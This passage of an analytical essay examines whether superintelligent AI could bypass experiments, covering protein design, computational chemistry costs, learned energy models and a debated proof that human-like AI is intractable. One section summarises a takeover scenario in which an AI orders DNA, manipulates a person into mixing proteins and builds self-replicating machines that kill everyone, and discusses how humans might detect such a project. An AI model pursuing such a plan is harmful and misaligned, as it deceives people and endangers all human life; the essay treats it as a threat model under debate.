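1. A network generates a backbone, the path of the chain through space.
2. A second network proposes sequences that should fold into that backbone.
3. A predictor such as AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of each sequence, and the designer keeps those that match.
4. A laboratory makes the remaining proteins and tests them.

In 2023, Joseph Watson and colleagues used the program RFdiffusion in this way to design proteins that stick to five chosen targets. About 19% of the designs they tested worked. If each design independently had that chance, testing 20 would give at least one success 98.5% of the time. In practice, the success rate varies a lot between targets. For BindCraft, a method published in 2025 that uses AlphaFold 2 directly to shape the design, it ranged from 10% to 100%.

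Enzymes are harder to design because they have to hold other molecules in exactly the right position while a reaction takes place. In 2025, Anna Lauko and colleagues designed enzymes that split a class of molecules called esters. The measured structures were within 1 ångström of the designs, but the enzymes were less efficient than many natural ones.

These results favour Yudkowsky's view that a clever designer can avoid the hard cases. They don't show that laboratories are unnecessary, because every method ends with a laboratory test, and with most methods a substantial share of the designs fail it.

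### What accurate chemistry costs

Designers of molecules unlike proteins have far fewer measured examples to learn from, and may have to calculate the molecules' behaviour from the laws of physics. Physicists have known the relevant law for almost all of chemistry, the Schrödinger equation, since the 1920s. It describes how electrons behave. But electrons all affect one another, so an exact solution has to cover every combination of their positions. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, one electron has 1,000 possible positions and 28 electrons have 10⁸⁴ combinations, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

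Chemists therefore use approximations. A common one, density functional theory (DFT), works mainly with the overall density of the electrons instead of their combinations. A more accurate one, called CCSD(T), first treats each electron as moving in the average field of the others, then corrects for how pairs of electrons stay apart and estimates the effect of groups of three. MP2 is a simpler correction for pairs. The table shows how the amount of computation grows with the size of the molecule, N, in the standard versions.

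| Method | Growth of cost | Twice the size | Ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | N³ | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| MP2 | N⁵ | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| CCSD(T) | N⁷ | 128 times | 10 million times |

The time needed for a CCSD(T) calculation grows as the seventh power of the number of atoms. If a molecule with 10 atoms takes an hour, one with 20 takes five days, one with 40 takes nearly two years and one with 80 takes about 240 years. A computer that is a million times faster can handle only about seven times as many atoms in the same time. Complexity theory would still classify this as an easy problem, because the growth is polynomial.

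The faster methods can get reaction rates wrong. Chemists usually aim for an error of at most 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), which CCSD(T) achieves for many ordinary molecules. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 5, and an error of 5 kcal/mol changes it by a factor of more than 4,000. DFT errors of several kcal/mol are common, and some are much larger.

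Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved in 2009 that DFT cannot be made exact and efficient for every system unless certain problems that seem hard even for quantum computers are easy. Like the folding theorems, this result covers the worst case, and chemists have found good shortcuts for ordinary molecules. Electrons that are far apart barely affect each other's movements, so a program can treat distant pairs roughly and use most of its computation on close ones. In 2013, Christoph Riplinger and colleagues used this to apply an approximate form of CCSD(T) to crambin, a protein with 644 atoms. Under the N⁷ rule, the calculation would have taken about five trillion times as much computation as one for a molecule with 10 atoms. The standard program's N⁷ growth is therefore not a lower bound for the problem.

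### The nanotechnology dispute

Yudkowsky's best-known scenario for a rapid takeover depends on designing molecules. In it, an AI sends DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and persuades someone to mix the products. The proteins assemble into a tiny factory, which builds stronger machines from diamond-like materials. These machines copy themselves and kill everyone. The scenario works quickly and secretly only if the AI gets nearly everything right by calculation.

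In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal argues that better theory will not make experiments unnecessary. The equations are too hard to solve exactly, and the usable approximations are either inaccurate or too slow for large systems. Titotal's example is calculating the band gap of a semiconductor, a range of energies that its electrons can't have. A simple method takes a minute for 100 electrons and two years for 10,000, and often gives half the true value. A better method takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons and 19,000 years for 10,000, and is still wrong by about 10% for some simple crystals.

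*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* also describes researchers who tried to build diamond structures a few atoms at a time. They designed a tip to carry a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and leave it there. Their calculations showed that the pair would readily bond to the surface. But pulling the tip away could lift the pair off again, which took less energy than leaving it behind. In simulations, a tip containing germanium left the pair on the surface in only one of five attempts, and a tip containing silicon never did. A later paper with a more advanced simulation reported that the germanium tip always worked.

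Only an experiment could settle which simulation was right, and no one managed to complete one. The physicist Philip Moriarty's team at Nottingham gave up on diamond after ten months because it was extremely hard to image the surface and see whether anything had happened. They moved to silicon and built a simple mechanical switch. Titotal guesses that molecular factories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all.

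Titotal mainly considers the next decade or so and assumes no intelligence explosion, so that guess isn't a forecast about superintelligence. The LessWrong post *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* makes the stronger claim that even a superintelligence would need focused physical research and the help of leading human laboratories, which could delay it by years.

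Yudkowsky answered that the same reasoning would have led someone in 2008 to conclude that a superintelligence could not solve protein folding. A sceptic could have pointed to the many weak forces, the delicate balance between them and the unstable intermediate stages. AlphaFold 2 then succeeded without being anywhere near superintelligent. He added that it would have been strange to predict that ordinary machine learning would solve folding for natural proteins in general but that a superintelligence couldn't find a few predictable special cases.

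This is a strong reply to the argument that the equations are hard, but a weaker one to the argument that data are missing. AlphaFold 2 learned from 170,000 measured structures instead of calculating the balance of forces from the Schrödinger equation, and no comparable collection exists for diamond-like machines. A superintelligence might need much less data, or might find designs so rigid and simple that rough calculations are good enough. We don't know whether such designs exist, and the success with proteins isn't much evidence about them, because evolution had already produced working protein machines.

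### Learning the energies

Researchers can calculate some of the missing data. They run a slow but accurate method on many small molecules, then train a neural network to predict the results far faster than the method can produce them. This could avoid the trade-off between speed and accuracy if what the network learns from small molecules also holds for large ones.

The largest such effort for molecules in 2025 was Open Molecules 2025, from Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its dataset contains more than 100 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms, which took about six billion processor hours. Networks trained on it can predict energies and forces about 10,000 times faster than DFT, but they can't be expected to be more accurate than the calculations they were trained on. The version of DFT used is among the best, but it still has a weighted average error of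 more than 3 kcal/mol on GMTKN55, a broad set of test reactions and interactions.

Microsoft's Skala, also from 2025, improves DFT itself. Every version of DFT uses a formula for the part of the electrons' interaction that the simple terms leave out, and chemists had designed these formulas by hand. Skala replaces the formula with a neural network trained on about 150,000 highly accurate energies of small molecules. Its average error is about 1 kcal/mol when predicting the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms. On the GMTKN55 benchmark, its first version had a weighted average error of about 4 kcal/mol, close to that of the best hand-designed formulas, which require more computation.

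Both projects weaken the argument that accurate chemistry calculations must remain infeasible for large systems, but they don't yet support designing a nanomachine without experiments. Titotal's carbon pairs on a diamond surface are unlike most of the training examples, and errors of a few kcal/mol can determine whether a step works. If each step works 99% of the time and one failure ruins the product, a 1,000-step build succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Natural cells handle this with error correction. A designer could do the same, but would also have to make the error correction work.

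### Experiments and missing data

Even unlimited computing power would not always remove the need for experiments, because the available facts sometimes don't determine the answer. Suppose 1,000 explanations fit everything known, and each experiment has two possible outcomes. Nine experiments have only 512 combinations of outcomes, so no strategy can always identify the right explanation with fewer than ten. This bound applies to every intelligence and doesn't depend on a conjecture such as P ≠ NP. But a better scientist may be able to rule out most of the explanations beforehand, or design an experiment with a thousand possible outcomes instead of two.

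The time each experiment takes can matter more than the number of experiments. In The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Gautam Mukunda argues that AI makes the fastest progress where feedback is quick and clear, as in mathematics and programming. Curing cancer requires experiments on living systems that can take years to respond. Greater intelligence might raise the share of experiments that succeed, he writes, but can't avoid that wait.

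Simple arithmetic supports him up to a point. If a ten-year project consists of eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for results, infinitely fast thinking makes it only five times faster. But better thinking can also reduce the number of rounds of testing. Laboratories can run many tests at once, so the total time depends mainly on how many rounds must follow one another. In 2017, Gabriel Rocklin and colleagues tested more than 15,000 small designed proteins in four rounds. They used the results of each round to improve the next, and the share of stable designs rose from 6% to 47%. A designer who already knew the lessons of the first three rounds could have started with the fourth.

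Titotal points out other delays, such as ordering parts, preparing samples and finding out why the last experiment failed. A Go program can play a huge number of practice games without these delays. Automated laboratories would help, but someone has to build them first. If an AI had hostile plans, each purchase and each failed test would give people a chance to notice. Titotal thinks we would have a good chance of stopping such a project if we looked for it.

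Some experiments take years because they measure what happens over years. A trial to show whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years takes at least five years, unless researchers find an earlier measurement that reliably predicts survival. They would need patient data to know that the measurement is reliable, though records from earlier trials might already contain that data.

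## A proof that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

AlphaFold learned from measured proteins, and language models learn largely from human-written text. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that learning from human examples can't produce human-like intelligence in any realistic amount of time, even with perfect data. The mathematics seems sound, but it applies to a more general problem than the one in the claim.

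### What the learner has to do

The paper describes a hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as needed from a distribution of human behaviour. Each sample pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, both written as strings of zeros and ones. A situation is at most n digits long. A behaviour is appropriate for a situation if people might display it there. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than a given limit K, that picks appropriate behaviours more often than random guessing does.

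The program only has to beat random guessing by a small margin. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ is the set of appropriate ones in situation s, a random guess is right with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. The program must be right with probability at least |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n), and Ingenia's method has to find such a program only with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. For example, if there are two behaviours, one of them appropriate, with n = 1,000 and d = 1, Ingenia succeeds if one attempt in 1,000 produces a program that is right 50.1% of the time.

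Ingenia's data also contain no errors or bias, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. They also allow that all the candidate programs may run in polynomial time, so the difficulty lies in finding the right one. They reason that if the problem is intractable even under these conditions, building human-like AI in the real world must be at least as hard.

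### How the proof works

The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The solver can draw random examples, each consisting of n bits and a label of 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program of size at most k predicts every label correctly.
2. No program of size at most k does noticeably better than guessing.

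"Noticeably" here means beating 50% by more than 1 in 2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. For n = 1,000 and c = ½, that is about one in three billion. The two cases are very different, yet telling them apart is NP-hard. There are about 2^k programs to consider, and the examples don't show which one to try.

A fast method for Ingenia's problem would settle the question:

1. Treat the n bits as a situation and the label as the behaviour, and run the method on the examples.
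2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program.
4. If that program clearly beats guessing, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

Suppose that whenever a perfect program exists, the method finds a program with 51% accuracy in one attempt out of 100. The probability that 1,000 attempts all fail is then about 1 in 23,000. A million fresh examples are enough to measure each program's accuracy to within a few tenths of a percentage point. If no program beats chance, the method can't produce one with 51% accuracy, however often it runs. A fast learning method would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance, and so for every problem in NP.

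The theorem assumes that no such algorithm exists, which means that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of yes-or-no problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. If randomness saves at most a polynomial factor, as most theorists believe, this is equivalent to assuming P ≠ NP. The claimed refutation of the ETH does not affect this assumption. Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up to human-level situations would take an astronomical amount of resources, but the assumption doesn't determine how much would be needed for situations of any particular length.

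### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one of its general abilities, such as language or reasoning. They call such systems "decoys". They also argue that building the abilities one at a time wouldn't help, because a fast way to build the pieces and join them would be a fast way to build the whole.

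They expect AI systems to look human-like in casual tests and to fail rigorous ones. They write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. That is reasonable advice for a psychologist, but it makes the conclusion hard to refute, because if a system passed every test so far, they could say it needed a harder one.

Van Rooij (2026) restated the underlying concepts on 12 September in *Computational complexity for hype immunity*. She defines an algorithm as a finite procedure that works when someone follows it "mindlessly", without filling in any gaps. She argues that if thinking is computation, whatever human minds compute must be tractable, meaning that some algorithm can compute it in a reasonable time.

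This fits the 2024 theorem, because a program can be easy to run but hard to find. Similarly, anyone who knows the combination to a lock can open it in seconds.

Van Rooij also describes a looser definition of tractability. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it can be solved in time that is exponential only in some parameter k that stays small, and polynomial in the input size n. A method that takes 2^k · n steps needs about a billion of them for k = 10 and n = 1,000,000. The theorem leaves open whether human behaviour has some feature that would keep the exponential part small.

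### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof switches from one distribution to another. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence.) The paper that presents the proof introduces D as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof lets D be any distribution that some polynomial-time program can sample from. The step from Perfect-vs-Chance depends on this, because it feeds the learner strings and labels unrelated to people. A method that worked only on human behaviour might fail on them. It then wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction.

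To show that something has gone wrong, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection. No step of the proof changes, so it would also imply that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, though neural networks have done this successfully since 2012. Success on one collection of photographs doesn't make a problem tractable in the formal sense, but Guerzhoy's other example avoids this objection. The proof also applies to learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, which is certainly easy to learn.

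The proof establishes that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, even though a short, efficient program could predict the labels. Computer scientists have known roughly this since Leslie Valiant founded the theory of learnability in 1984. To support its headline claim, the paper would have to show that every fast method fails on one particular distribution, that of human behaviour.

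Guerzhoy also rejects the claim that Ingenia's advantages make the theorem a lower bound on the real task. Perfect data make Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's, but having to handle any distribution may make it much harder. He claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that it is learnable.

*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem, has since accepted Guerzhoy's critique, but van Rooij and colleagues don't seem to have published a direct reply. The nearest thing to a defence is that the distributions in the proof aren't completely arbitrary, because a polynomial-time program must be able to sample from them. According to Guerzhoy, the paper and van Rooij's social media posts both treat this point as important, but he answers that the condition excludes far too little. It still allows behaviour that no one has observed in people,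 such as responding to every situation with the output of a cryptographic hash function.

### A rule that is hard to learn until it has structure

An example shows how much the choice of distribution matters. Each situation is a random string of 1,000 bits. The right behaviour is to output 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain secret positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. One training example in ten has the wrong label.

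There are about 10³⁰¹ possible sets of secret positions, and a guess that gets all but one position right still agrees with the true rule only half the time, no better than chance. If all the labels were correct, each example would give an equation over 0 and 1, and Gaussian elimination would find the positions quickly. But the chance that 1,000 examples are all labeled correctly is only about 1 in 10⁴⁶. The best known methods for the general problem take only slightly less than exponential time, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes that rely on its difficulty.

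Now suppose the secret positions always form one unbroken run, such as positions 212 to 640. A learner that knows this can compare each of the 500,500 possible runs with the same 200 examples. The right run agrees with about 180 of the examples, and a wrong one with about 100. This takes about 100 million comparisons, which a computer can do in seconds. The general problem is as hard as before, but that doesn't matter to a learner that faces only unbroken runs.

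Researchers call a learner's built-in preference for certain patterns its inductive bias. Convolutional networks, the type that first did well on ImageNet, have a bias towards patterns among neighbouring pixels, which suits photographs. Guerzhoy thinks a proof about human-like AI would have to address the possibility that some bias suits human behaviour equally well. Researchers may never find such a bias, but he knows of no proof that it can't exist.

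The difficulty also depends on the learning method. *The subset parity learning problem* describes the same puzzle as a game in which one player picks the secret positions and the other picks a learning algorithm. For algorithms that use only averages over many examples, which is roughly how neural networks train, the chance of reaching even 51% accuracy is exponentially small. This result holds when every label is correct, and it doesn't assume P ≠ NP. Gaussian elimination easily solves the version with correct labels, so the limit applies to one style of learning, much as the conjecture about combinatorial algorithms applies to one style of matrix multiplication.

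### Attempts to repair the proof

A corrected proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which no one has. It would also have to cover a family of distributions, because a single fixed distribution would be too easy in the formal sense. A method that ignored the data and printed the right program would count as a fast solution, even if nobody knew which program to print. The same is true of a single question like the Riemann hypothesis.

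Another way to repair the proof would be to look for parts of human behaviour that are hard to learn. People can follow algorithms with pen and paper, and some algorithms produce outputs that are very hard to learn from examples alone. Guerzhoy replies that the data may also include the intermediate steps on the paper, which could make learning much easier, or computer code for the algorithm. Leaving such things out could make the task impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, no one can learn to predict messages encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key used only once, if the key is secret. But a human-like AI doesn't have to predict them, since a person without the key couldn't either.

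Probabilities offer a way to cope with parts like these. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, notes that a process such as scrambling a random string with a hash function can be easy to sample from even when the probabilities of its outcomes are hard to compute. Fortnow suggests that learning models manage complexity better because they stick to distributions whose probabilities they can compute. For instance, a language model that can't decipher an encrypted line can treat all characters there as equally likely and still predict the rest of the page well.

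The general problem remains hard when the learner has to generate behaviour instead of labelling it. *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* proves that if no fast method can learn to classify examples from every distribution that is easy to sample, then no fast method can learn to generate new examples in general either. The theorem doesn't show that this holds for each class of patterns separately, so here too a particular problem could be easier than the general one.

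Hirahara and Nanashima come closer to describing which distributions are learnable. They study inductive inference, which is predicting how a sequence continues. They show, without unproven assumptions, that an efficient method exists for exactly those distributions whose sequences can be compressed in a certain way. They also prove that efficient inductive inference is feasible if NP problems are easy on average, which could be true even if P ≠ NP. Applying their criterion to human behaviour would still require knowing how far a fast program can compress that behaviour.

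### What present systems show

Success on many tasks can't refute the theorem, because the theorem is about a method that works on every distribution as situations grow longer. A language model that answers questions well has succeeded on one distribution, with situations of limited length.

The theorem looks strong because its standard is so low, but the low standard also makes it less plausible that the theorem applies to people. Suppose only 1% of situations are as simple as a greeting or a short sum. A program that handled these and guessed at random elsewhere would beat chance by up to one percentage point, which is well above the required margin for long situations. Van Rooij and colleagues write that the AI systems produced in practice fail even this standard. That seems wrong for ordinary conversation, where language models often give replies that a person might give, and choosing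 characters at random would almost never produce one. Meeting such a low standard doesn't make a system human-like. Present systems may well differ from people in important ways, but showing that requires careful experiments rather than this theorem.

The theorem does count against one argument that human-level AI is inevitable, which is that a general learning method, given enough data, will always quickly find a short program for human behaviour if one exists. No method has that guarantee unless NP is contained in BPP. Van Rooij and colleagues also say that anyone who calls success inevitable needs a proof that a tractable procedure exists. But a forecast can rest on a good track record instead. Engineers expect SAT solvers to handle next year's chip designs, although no theory explains why those inputs are easy.

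Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced creatures with human language. If a physical process could do this tractably only if P = NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. He finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe that such an event happened.

His argument works against the view that no efficient physical process can produce human-level minds, but van Rooij and colleagues make a narrower claim about learning from samples of human behaviour. Evolution had no such samples. It also took billions of years to produce minds of one size, so its success doesn't show how quickly the resources needed grow for larger ones.
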